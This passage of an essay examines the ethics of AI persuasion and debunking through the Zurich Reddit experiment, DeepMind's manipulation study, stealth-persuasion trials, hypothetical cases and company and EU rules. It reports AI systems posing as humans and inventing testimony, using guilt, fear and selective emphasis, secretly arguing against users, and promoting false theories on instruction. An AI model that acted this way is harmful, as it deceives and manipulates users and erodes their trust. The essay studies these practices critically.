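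The reaction is still informative because the critics objected to the method. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators complained about the deception, the profiling and the lack of consent, and wrote that even a well-designed study of this kind would be unethical. Nearly all of these objections would still apply even if all 137 people who awarded deltas had given up a false belief.

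An invented identity misleads people about the source, and it is often part of the argument too. When someone describes what happened after he was abused as a teenager, readers take it as testimony. If a model made it up, it is invented evidence, like the made-up engineer who helped talk Paul out of believing in the moon hoax. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought that only the words mattered because everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym, but a person with a pseudonym can still report something that really happened to them.

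Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University research lab that studies online communities, worried that people who go to the forum to have their assumptions challenged may stop if they suspect that the challengers are bots. This is a reason for a veritist to object, because the forum helps people find their mistakes. An evaluator who scored each conversation separately would miss this damage to the forum.

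The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as important to society. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Retraction Watch later learned that the commission had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow. The university formally warned the principal investigator but said that the study yielded important insights at minimal risk and that the university had no power to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The researchers then decided not to publish. They have permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

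### Measuring the method separately

The Zurich team measured only whether people changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also measured the method of persuasion. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or their preference between two invented food supplements. Some then talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards with one-sided information. Gemini always had a hidden goal of moving people towards one side. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics with about half of the people who talked to it, and not to deceive the rest or invent misinformation. Afterwards, the researchers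 gave people chances to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

Another model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. If these rates applied independently to each reply, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one tactic about 84% of the time with those instructions and 37% of the time without.

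The two versions of Gemini differed much less in their effects on people. On public policy, both were better than the cards at changing people's views and getting them to sign petitions, with no significant difference between them. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, and in health it was better at reversing opposing views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success. They could have missed small differences, since a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that two effects are equal.

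Results also differed by tactic. People changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

This is a serious problem for any test based on results alone. Such a test can catch bad methods only if they change the results, and on public policy, where the researchers counted the tactics, they made no detectable difference. The study measured movement towards an assigned side, which need not be the true one, but taking truth into account would not help. If both versions moved people equally far towards a true claim, they would produce the same gain in accuracy, as happened with Ines and Paul. An evaluator who only counted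 manipulative tactics would also be poor at predicting which version changes more minds, so anyone who cares about both methods and results has to measure both.

Some AI conversations that debunk conspiracy theories also use pressure, such as warnings about the harm the theories do. The AI gave these warnings more often than usual in conversations about the Charlie Kirk assassination. An example in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* is "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." The families may well be hurt, but that is not evidence about whether the gunman had help. Someone who drops the question out of shame may end up with a more accurate belief without having learned anything about the shooting.

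Judging by results can also excuse a method because it failed. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret campaign moved people by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is reassuring about elections, but an evaluator who looked only at the results would worry about the open conversation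 and hardly notice the secret campaign, which most people would probably find more objectionable.

### When the false belief is dangerous

Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation *pro tanto* harmful, which means something else could outweigh the harm. Suppose a man with a serious infection refuses antibiotics because he thinks drug companies put tracking devices in them. He won't listen to a chatbot, but he would listen to a retired nurse. Many people would let the chatbot claim to be a retired nurse, because the lie is small, he might die without it, and he would probably forgive it afterwards. Even Breakey allows for rare emergencies.

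This argument works only if deception does better than honesty, and the evidence for that is mixed. Inventing facts doesn't seem to help, since GPT-4o lowered belief by about as much when 4% of its claims were false as when 12% were. Those figures come from separate studies, but they don't suggest that honest debunkers are at a disadvantage. Being open about the aim also seems to reduce the effect only slightly, judging by the experiments that varied the debunking conversation.

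There is better evidence that a false identity makes an AI more persuasive. In Ballot's experiment, 18% of the people who thought they were debating a human ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 12% of those who knew about the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Roughly a third of the human-label group saw through the deception, despite the spelling mistakes and office hours. If a health service did this, such people would know it had lied to them and might then doubt its accurate advice too. Ballot and colleagues also measured belief only right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the extra change lasted or led anyone to get vaccinated.

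None of these experiments quite matches the situation of the man with the infection. The case for lying is strongest for people who have already rejected honest arguments, but no one has tried honest arguments first and then tested deception on the people who weren't persuaded. The average effects could hide a few people for whom a lie would change the outcome.

A company can't program a chatbot to lie to this man alone. It needs a rule for when to lie, such as "when a false belief threatens someone's life", and the chatbot will sometimes be wrong about which beliefs are false or dangerous. If the rule applied in 100,000 conversations and the chatbot misjudged 2% of them, it would deceive 2,000 people for no good reason. A rule like this could lead the chatbot to hide a vaccine's side effects, as in Tarsney's example. Users would eventually learn about the rule, and then fewer of them would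 believe real nurses they met online.

Asking people in advance could make such a rule more acceptable. Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article mentioned the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without hearing the details. Ballot's participants had done roughly that when they agreed to studies involving deception. A health service could ask its patients whether its chatbot may pose as a human if their life appears to be in danger. Those who agreed would have consented to the lie, but they would also have a reason to doubt anyone who wrote to them claiming to be a retired nurse.

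## Accurate changes of mind that people do not endorse

Patients who agree in advance to a life-saving lie have at least had a say in it. But without being lied to, someone can end up with a more accurate belief through a conversation she never asked for and does not approve of.

Suppose Joan is 61 and is 85% sure that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, caused her son's autism. He is 30 and she has no other children, so she will probably never make another decision about childhood vaccines. For twenty years she has belonged to a group of parents who share the belief and treat her as their expert on the research. Most of her friends are in the group. The belief also lets her blame a drug company for her son's difficulties instead of herself.

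She asks a chatbot to help her plan a quiet holiday for the two of them and mentions the vaccine in passing. The chatbot suggests a cottage by the sea, then explains that Danish researchers followed more than 650,000 children and found no more autism among those who had the vaccine than among those who didn't. It adds that parents often first notice autism at about the age when children get the vaccine, which makes the two seem connected. The chatbot is polite, everything it tells her is true, and it leaves out nothing important. Her confidence falls to 40%.

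Her accuracy gain is 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, about four times the average gain from the standard debunking conversation. She stops going to the group because she can no longer endorse its leaflets. At night she wonders whether she did something wrong during the pregnancy. A month later she tells her sister that the chatbot was probably right and that she wishes it had stuck to the holiday.

Joan accepts the new belief but doesn't endorse the change. The conversation would probably pass any test of accuracy, since the claims were true and her confidence now fits the evidence better. It would also pass Tarsney's test, which is based on what people would believe with all the information and time to think.

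Part of her complaint is that she didn't ask to be corrected. That can't be all of it, because she would hardly have minded if the chatbot had told her, without being asked, that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon. An unrequested correction seems to matter more when the person benefited from the old belief.

People can also object to the manner of a correction. In an interview published by To Vima, David Rand described experiments, not yet written up, in which his team made a debunking chatbot affirming, neutral or condescending. The condescending version was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew it was an AI. When they thought they were talking to an expert, it worked as well as the others.

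### The argument from respect

Marshall's argument in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* supports Joan. It concerns attempts to change a belief significantly by rational persuasion, so it applies even when the persuader is honest. *Prima facie* means that such persuasion is disrespectful unless some further fact defeats the charge.

Marshall makes two psychological assumptions about political beliefs, which he thinks also hold for some religious beliefs and for factual beliefs that matter politically. The first is that people maintain these beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to their truth, such as keeping their friends, thinking well of themselves or coping with the fear of death. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Dan Kahan, an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her place in her community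 for holding the wrong one. The second is that people, or those around them, treat such beliefs as a sign of good judgment. Both assumptions hold for Joan's belief.

Marshall thinks respecting people involves reasoning with them as equals and not interfering with what they are trying to do, even when it is foolish, unless it wrongs someone else. Holding on to a belief to keep one's friends counts as something a person is trying to do. Marshall argues that a persuader will therefore go wrong however they handle such personal reasons for belief.

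If he ignores them, he is insensitive. The chatbot did this to Joan when it treated the vaccine only as a question about Danish children and ignored what she would lose by accepting the answer. If he mentions them, he is uncivil. A chatbot that told Joan she believed in the vaccine theory mostly because of her friends might be right, but she prides herself on her reading and would be insulted. If he works around them without saying so, he is manipulative. The chatbot might have praised her research and casually mentioned a friendly group for parents of autistic adults, to make the old belief easier to give up.

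Marshall's real-life example of manipulation is a method that canvassers have used to reduce prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants. They tell personal stories, listen without judging, and invite voters to state the implications aloud. Conversations of about ten minutes can shift opinions by several percentage points for months. But the canvassers seem open-minded while having a fixed goal, and they don't disclose their training in how stories lower people's defences. Marshall thinks a persuader manipulates someone if he misleads her and also treats her as a psychological subject instead of a fellow reasoner. This is awkward for chatbot designers, because he also thinks working around people's personal reasons is often the most compassionate approach.

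Persuasion may not be insensitive if people consent to it, but only if they know what they are agreeing to. Marshall imagines a man at a stall whose sign invites passers-by to change his mind about the moon landings. He has asked for an argument, but a skilled persuader who took apart his whole worldview while he was visibly distressed could still be insensitive. Joan might therefore have had some complaint even if she had asked about the vaccine. Persuasion may also not be insensitive if staying silent could harm others. If Joan's pregnant niece relied on her for vaccine advice, most people would want the chatbot to speak up.

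Even a justified intervention can leave what Marshall calls a moral remainder. His example is a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention and invites you to try to stop him. You might be right to hide his car keys and still owe him an apology.

Trust is the other main defeater, since old friends who have corrected each other for years can be blunt without being rude. AI companions can seem like such friends. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a false belief after a social chatbot has made an error: the chatbot itself, an expert or a web page. All three reduced the false belief equally, but people who felt more connected to the chatbot changed their minds more than others did only when the chatbot corrected itself. Marshall warns that faking a trusting relationship is a tempting way to manipulate people, and a feeling of connection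 to a chatbot might have the same effect without anyone intending it.

The first assumption is open to challenge. Costello and colleagues concluded that their 2024 study cast doubt on theories that explain conspiracy beliefs mainly by psychological needs, because so many believers changed their minds when they saw good evidence. Marshall's answer is that maintaining a belief includes choosing what to read and whom to spend time with, so someone can avoid contrary evidence for personal reasons and still respond to it when a chatbot presents it. The same study partly supports him. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), compared with 12 to 17 points for believers in general. Treated participants also became more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed their theory,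 who in Joan's case are her friends.

The comparison between an argument and hiding someone's keys is better than it first looks. The cousin can't drive without the keys, whereas Joan was free to ignore the Danish study. But people can't decide what to believe, and once she had understood the study, she couldn't choose to be 85% sure again. The harder problem for Marshall is how strong the presumption is. Anyone who publishes an unwelcome fact upsets somebody's reasons for ignoring it, and few people would want journalists to apologise each time. Marshall himself favours persuasion and rejects the slogan that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. His argument is most convincing in a case like Joan's, where the old belief helped her a lot and did little harm to anyone else.

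One of his suggestions is that the chatbot could have had a more modest aim, mentioning that large studies contradict her view and offering to say more if she wanted.

### Choosing not to know

Many people would turn that offer down. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance, a conscious choice not to seek or use information. For example, when the geneticist James Watson had his genome sequenced, he asked not to learn whether he carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

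In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero measured how common such choices are by asking representative samples in two European countries whether they would want to know about ten events in advance. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about bad events, such as a death or a divorce, and between 40% and 70% would rather not know about good ones, such as the sex of an unborn child. Only 1% consistently wanted to know. The questions were hypothetical, but the figures make it doubtful that everyone wants the truth whatever it is.

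Choosing not to know deserves less respect when it affects other people. Watson's choice mainly affected himself, but a parent who would rather not read about measles is also choosing for a child. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues pooled experiments in which people could easily find out how their decisions would affect someone else. About 40% chose not to, and people behaved less generously when they could remain ignorant.

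The research fits Joan's case imperfectly because Watson knew there was a fact he didn't have, whereas Joan thinks she already knows what caused her son's autism. She can't decline to learn that she is wrong unless somebody hints that she might be. Telling her that large studies disagree, and asking whether she wants to hear more, already tells her most of the answer. The only way to give her a real choice is to ask beforehand, in general terms, whether she wants the chatbot to point out mistakes, but she would then answer without knowing which belief was in question.

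### What participants said

Many people do welcome correction. According to Popular Science, some participants in the 2024 study thanked the chatbot for helping them see the other side. One, who had been discussing the Illuminati, wrote that this was the first time anyone had given them "a response that made real, logical, sense". The rest of the comment doesn't make clear whether the participant had stopped believing in the Illuminati, so they may have been grateful for the conversation rather than for a change of mind.

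Costello and colleagues asked for comments more systematically in *Just the Facts*, but they asked only the 584 people whose belief rating had fallen what they found persuasive, and only the 474 whose rating had stayed the same or risen why they were unpersuaded. The unpersuaded complained of thin evidence, a lack of depth, and an AI that was untrustworthy or not objective. Joan would have been in the first group, so she could have named the Danish study, but no question invited her to say that she wished she had never heard of it.

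Approval is also a poor guide to accuracy. In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and participants rated the AI before learning that it might have misled them. The table gives the averages from Study 1.

| Rating | Scale | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave new information | 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
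| Strength of its arguments | 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in the person's trust in AI | on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The gaps are modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the case for the theory would have rated the AI's arguments higher about six times out of ten. But the AI that was mostly wrong was rated better on all four measures, and people thought it no more biased than the other AI. The ratings in Study 2 followed the same pattern, though the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

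The researchers suggest that the AI arguing for the theory seemed friendlier because participants had all chosen theories they found partly credible, so it agreed with their judgment while the other AI challenged it. Its claims may also have seemed more informative because they were surprising. One participant in Study 2 was 49% sure that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, this person was 99% sure and wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". After the correction, they were 10% sure. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and it isn't typical, but it shows how completely someone's approval can depend on not knowing how the persuasion worked.

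People can have good reasons to trust a source and still be misled by it. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, some assistants had a record of helping participants before arguing for a false answer. These assistants succeeded 96% of the time and shifted confidence towards the false answer by 49 percentage points, whereas assistants with a mixed record succeeded 71% of the time. Relying on an advisor with a good record is sensible, and most people would endorse it, but here it led participants to believe something false.

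So if the person's approval were the only requirement, the chemtrails conversation would be acceptable and Joan's would not. The truth criterion gives the opposite results. Someone who thinks both conversations went wrong needs to consider both whether the belief is true and whether the person approves of how it changed.

### Corrections nobody requested

Chatbots already correct people unasked. Euronews (2025) reported that researchers told Claude 3.5 they believed the Chinese government had lent dragons to zoos, then asked it whether they held that belief. Claude replied that dragons are mythical and that "clearly you don't believe this because it's incorrect". Other chatbots also tended to correct a false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. These were older models, but the error matters for someone like Joan. If she wants help explaining to her doctor what she has believed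 for twenty years, the chatbot first has to accept that she believes it.

Survey evidence on whether people want such corrections is thin. In March 2026, Verasight surveyed 1,000 American adults for *Views on AI in elections*. It found that 63% were uncomfortable with the idea of using a chatbot to help decide how to vote, and about 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check things they had seen online or heard from someone. People who ask a chatbot to check someone else's claim may feel differently about one that corrects their own claims unasked.

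The question will matter more if companies act on the 2024 study. Costello and colleagues doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and one of their suggestions was AI-run social media accounts that reply to people who post conspiracy theories. Their experiment provides little evidence of how people would receive such replies, because its participants had signed up for a study and agreed to a conversation. On Marshall's account, a public reply is also worse than a private one because it threatens people's standing with their friends as well as their opinion of themselves.

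### Being glad of it later

One could defend the chatbot on the grounds that people often resent a correction at first and are grateful later. In a year Joan may have new friends, and may have learned that nothing she did in pregnancy was to blame. Marshall discusses a similar idea from the philosopher William Talbott, that an intervention can be justified if the person's own most reliable judgment about her good, perhaps made afterwards, would endorse it. Marshall replies that it is rarely obvious that she would endorse it when the belief ties her to a group. The chatbot couldn't have known that evening whether Joan would find new friends.

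The evidence that people are grateful later is indirect. In the 2024 study, people's belief in their theories stayed lower for two months, but a belief can last without the person's approval, as Joan's does. People expressed thanks just after talking to the chatbot, so their thanks can't show whether anyone who was annoyed that day felt differently later.

Researchers could ask people again after a few months, but people tend to approve of their own changes of mind, as Bob did after he was converted to conspiracy theories. It would be more informative to first show them the chatbot's instructions and any false claims it made, then ask whether they were glad their minds had changed.

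Disclosure can also make persuasion less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had 1,500 people discuss British policy questions with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and varied only what the survey told them about it. Those who learned that it intended to persuade them changed their views less, but they weren't detectably angrier. If some shifts depend on people not knowing the chatbot's aim, later approval from people who still don't know it does little to justify those shifts.

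The chemtrails believer lost their enthusiasm after a full explanation. Joan would keep her new belief after one, because the chatbot told her nothing false and had no hidden instructions. She could reread the whole conversation, agree with every line, and still wish it had ended with the cottage.

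## Training targets, company rules and law

Joan's chatbot corrected one mistake in one conversation. A developer who accepted the truth criterion could train a chatbot to correct as many mistakes as possible, rewarding it for making users' beliefs more accurate. That would make the criterion's blind spots more dangerous. An evaluator who scores finished conversations may overlook a bad method, but a chatbot trained to get high scores will find that method and keep using it if it works.

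### Twelve drafts

Suppose Victor is 70% confident that measles is harmless to healthy children, which is false. A chatbot drafts twelve replies to him. A second model predicts how confident he would be after reading each one, and the chatbot sends the draft predicted to make his belief most accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies in nearly the same way, but for persuasiveness alone. The table shows four of the drafts, with made-up predictions.

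| Draft | Victor's predicted confidence | Predicted accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full account: one to three in every thousand children with measles die, and most recover | 45% | 0.29 |
| One-sided list: the deaths and hospital admissions, without the recoveries | 35% | 0.37 |
| Invented nurse: a made-up story about a nurse whose healthy son died | 25% | 0.43 |
| Dying child: a long description of a rare brain disease that measles can cause years later, then a question about how Victor would live with himself | 20% | 0.45 |

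The chatbot sends the draft about the dying child, and every claim in it is true. Victor may now think that the brain disease is common, but the score measures only his belief that measles is harmless. Scoring that belief against a probability instead of a true-or-false verdict doesn't help, because the evidence puts the probability that measles is harmless close to zero, and the drafts still rank in the same order.

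Appeals to fear may not work this well in practice. In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, people changed their minds less in conversations that contained them. But the system needs only one draft that should work on Victor, even if the tactic doesn't work on average. Akbulut and colleagues found a manipulative tactic in 8.8% of Gemini's replies on public policy when they hadn't asked for any. If each of twelve drafts independently had that chance of containing one, about two-thirds of sets of twelve would include at least one manipulative draft. The chatbot would then send a manipulative draft about two-thirds of the time if such drafts always had the highest predicted gain, and 8.8% of the time if they had no advantage. The actual rate is probably in between, and choosing drafts by accuracy gain doesn't keep it near 8.8%.

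The developer also has to specify which claims are true. If one of these verdicts is wrong, the same procedure will find the most effective way to talk people out of a true belief.

### Scoring the claims or the method

The developer could reward accurate claims instead. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for similar rules, under which AI systems would be judged by what they say and not by the effects of saying it. Judging by effects would require tracing consequences well beyond the statement, and would miss people who never realised that they had been deceived.

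They also preferred requiring a system's statements to be true over requiring the system to believe them. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, and a system rewarded for a falsehood could come to believe it and then pass an honesty test. Since no system can be right about everything, they settled on the rule Tarsney cites, against "negligent falsehoods" that a system should have caught. This rule handles changing verdicts better than the accuracy gain does. A chatbot that repeated the World Health Organization's guidance on airborne spread in March 2020 was wrong but probably not negligent.

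Evans and colleagues worried that training on feedback such as clicks could produce "optimised falsehoods" without the developers knowing. A rule against negligent falsehoods would remove the invented nurse from Victor's drafts but leave the dying child, because the rule covers only falsehoods and a system can also optimise its choice of true statements.

They also warned that any body that decides what counts as true will make mistakes, and that a government or party could take control of it and use it for censorship. So they proposed that the rules should target only egregious untruths, that AI systems should remain free to suggest unconventional views, and that adjudicators should not rely heavily on precedent. These limits make the standard safer but also weaken it.

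Developers could also penalise manipulative methods directly. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including training a model to recognise manipulation and using people's judgments of replies as feedback. A penalty on appeals to fear and guilt would stop the chatbot from bringing up the dying child. It would then send Victor the one-sided list, so the penalty would also have to cover omissions for him to get the full account.

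Detectors also make mistakes. At the rate of manipulation that Akbulut and colleagues found, a set of twelve drafts has about a two-thirds chance of containing a manipulative one. If a detector catches nine in ten of these drafts, the chance that the set contains an undetected one falls to about 10%. But the drafts it misses will be the hardest to recognise, and a chatbot trained against the detector could learn to write more of them.

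False alarms may be the bigger difficulty. One to three in every thousand children with measles die, which is frightening, and Victor needs to know it. A detector that penalised any frightening statement would train the chatbot to leave the figure out. The detector has to assess whether the fear is in proportion to the danger, which requires knowing how dangerous measles is. So a rule about method still depends on getting the facts about measles right, though it doesn't require deciding how confident Victor should end up.

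If the developer first penalises false claims, omissions and pressure, the accuracy gain can be useful for choosing among the remaining drafts. Two honest accounts of measles may differ a lot in how clearly they explain the risk, and it seems reasonable to send Victor the one he is more likely to understand.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in its *Model Spec* (2025), including red lines that apply to every use of them. The company promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", with no exception for manipulation that leads to the truth. OpenAI rewrote much of the document on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

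The new version also addresses the excuse that a person would later approve of being manipulated. Victor's chatbot might correctly predict that he would thank it once he had read more about measles. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out information or consequences that the person has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wrote this about what people want. If it is extended to what they believe, which is a small step, it rules out manipulating people into beliefs they would probably endorse later, even if the prediction is right.

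The Spec's rules mainly concern method, and they would not permit the dying child. Joan's case is less clear because her chatbot was honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves as one of the five values. That value could support either telling Joan about the Danish study or leaving her to plan her holiday. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A health service could presumably instruct the model to argue for vaccination, but it could not instruct the model to manipulate parents.

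Anthropic's rules for Claude lead to the same verdict on different grounds. The honesty section of the company's constitution, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "Non-deceptive, Non-manipulative" among the qualities Anthropic wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Whether or not Victor's final belief is true, these rules exclude the one-sided list and the invented nurse. They probably exclude the dying child too, since a disease that few children get is a poor guide to how dangerous measles usually is.

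Published rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In the bunking studies, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a false theory when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused. We can't infer much from either result about whether the models would refuse to manipulate someone into a *true* belief, the case where a developer would be most tempted to make an exception.

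Google DeepMind's framework measures manipulation but does not set limits on it. Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation "always creates process harm", so frightening Victor into a true belief harms him even if he benefits from the result. Because this harm is only *pro tanto*, the framework leaves open whether a good enough result could justify the manipulation.

The researchers give a practical reason for measuring method as well as result. Before a company releases a model, it can observe what the model writes much more reliably than how that writing will affect readers. Their measure of results, how far people move towards an assigned side, doesn't take truth into account either.

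### The European ban

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act depends on harm in a way the company rules do not. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or others. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that already contained all these conditions.

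Suppose the dying child frightens Victor so much that he sleeps badly for a week and has his daughter vaccinated. The message may have impaired his judgment, and it led him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. But a vaccination and a week of bad sleep are hardly significant harm, so Article 5 would almost certainly permit the message. If Victor changed his mind but did not act on it, the ban would not apply, because it covers decisions and not beliefs.

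The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, give the similar example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission does not consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, even if people find quitting stressful.

The Act therefore bans only what is bad in both method and result. Its test of the result is harm, not whether the person ends up with true beliefs. A chatbot that manipulated someone into the false belief that China lends dragons to zoos would also escape the ban, since the belief would do little harm. A chatbot that used shame to convince someone of accurate facts about calories could fall under it, if the likely result was an eating disorder.

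There are good reasons for a high threshold in a law that carries heavy fines. Regulators would struggle to police every flattering or alarming sentence a chatbot writes, and a ban without a threshold might catch ordinary advertising. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that harm too small to meet the threshold for one person may add up to a great deal across a society. They also note that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which supplements the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

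Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement does not depend on harm, so a health service whose chatbot posed as a retired nurse could break it even if every patient benefited.

### People who ask a chatbot what is true

Many people ask chatbots to check facts in public. On X, users can tag xAI's chatbot Grok in a reply to ask about someone else's post. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined the platform. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

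The answers were about as reliable as a comparison with human fact-checkers can show, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports later figures from the same team, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers agree much less here than PolitiFact and Snopes do, perhaps because people on X ask about vague or half-true posts that a fact-checking site would not choose.

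Agreement of this kind doesn't show how often Grok is right, which matters to anyone who believes it. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a post and moves to 80% if Grok calls it true or to 20% if Grok calls it false. Her squared error falls by 0.21 when Grok is right and rises by 0.39 when it is wrong. By that measure, her belief becomes more accurate on average only if Grok is right more than 65% of the time.

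AI models are probably less reliable when news is breaking. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting its questions to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own answers. Some models' answers wrongly attributed pictures and footage to Iran or Israel, and described AI-generated political banners as real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found similar problems a year earlier.

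Wack and Warren studied a different set of requests, 47,899 posted to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. When Perplexity judged a sample of the posts, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding those it couldn't resolve. So about half of the posts that people doubted seem to have been accurate. Nearly all the debunking experiments try to lower belief, so they mostly don't test whether AI can persuade people to believe accurate posts they doubt. Community Notes, X's system for corrections by users, doesn't address those doubts either, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post.

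In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by chatbots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it, which did not happen with Perplexity. This suggests that whether people accept a chatbot's fact-checks depends partly on how they feel about the company that makes it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that a chatbot's verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, even though the chatbot recognised 90% of the false ones. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

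Neither experiment observed people on X, and the records from X don't include anyone's beliefs before or after an answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges on X from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once and that its answers usually reached small audiences. Someone who asked only once may have been satisfied with the answer or may have stopped trusting Grok.

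The records are more useful for judging method. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. So most people who asked got a verdict with little they could check. Trusting such a verdict may be reasonable if the source has a good record, as it is with a doctor. But the debunking conversations were very different, because the AI responded at length to each person's own reasons, and a high rate of correct answers would not show that difference.

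These requests have an advantage over Joan's conversation because somebody asked, but the person who wrote the post and the others reading the thread did not. A request also may not be a real question. A model that Wack and Warren used to classify the messages marked 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some people tag Grok to mock the person who wrote a post. If Grok then gives a correct answer and the poster deletes the post, the record doesn't show whether the poster learned something or was only embarrassed.
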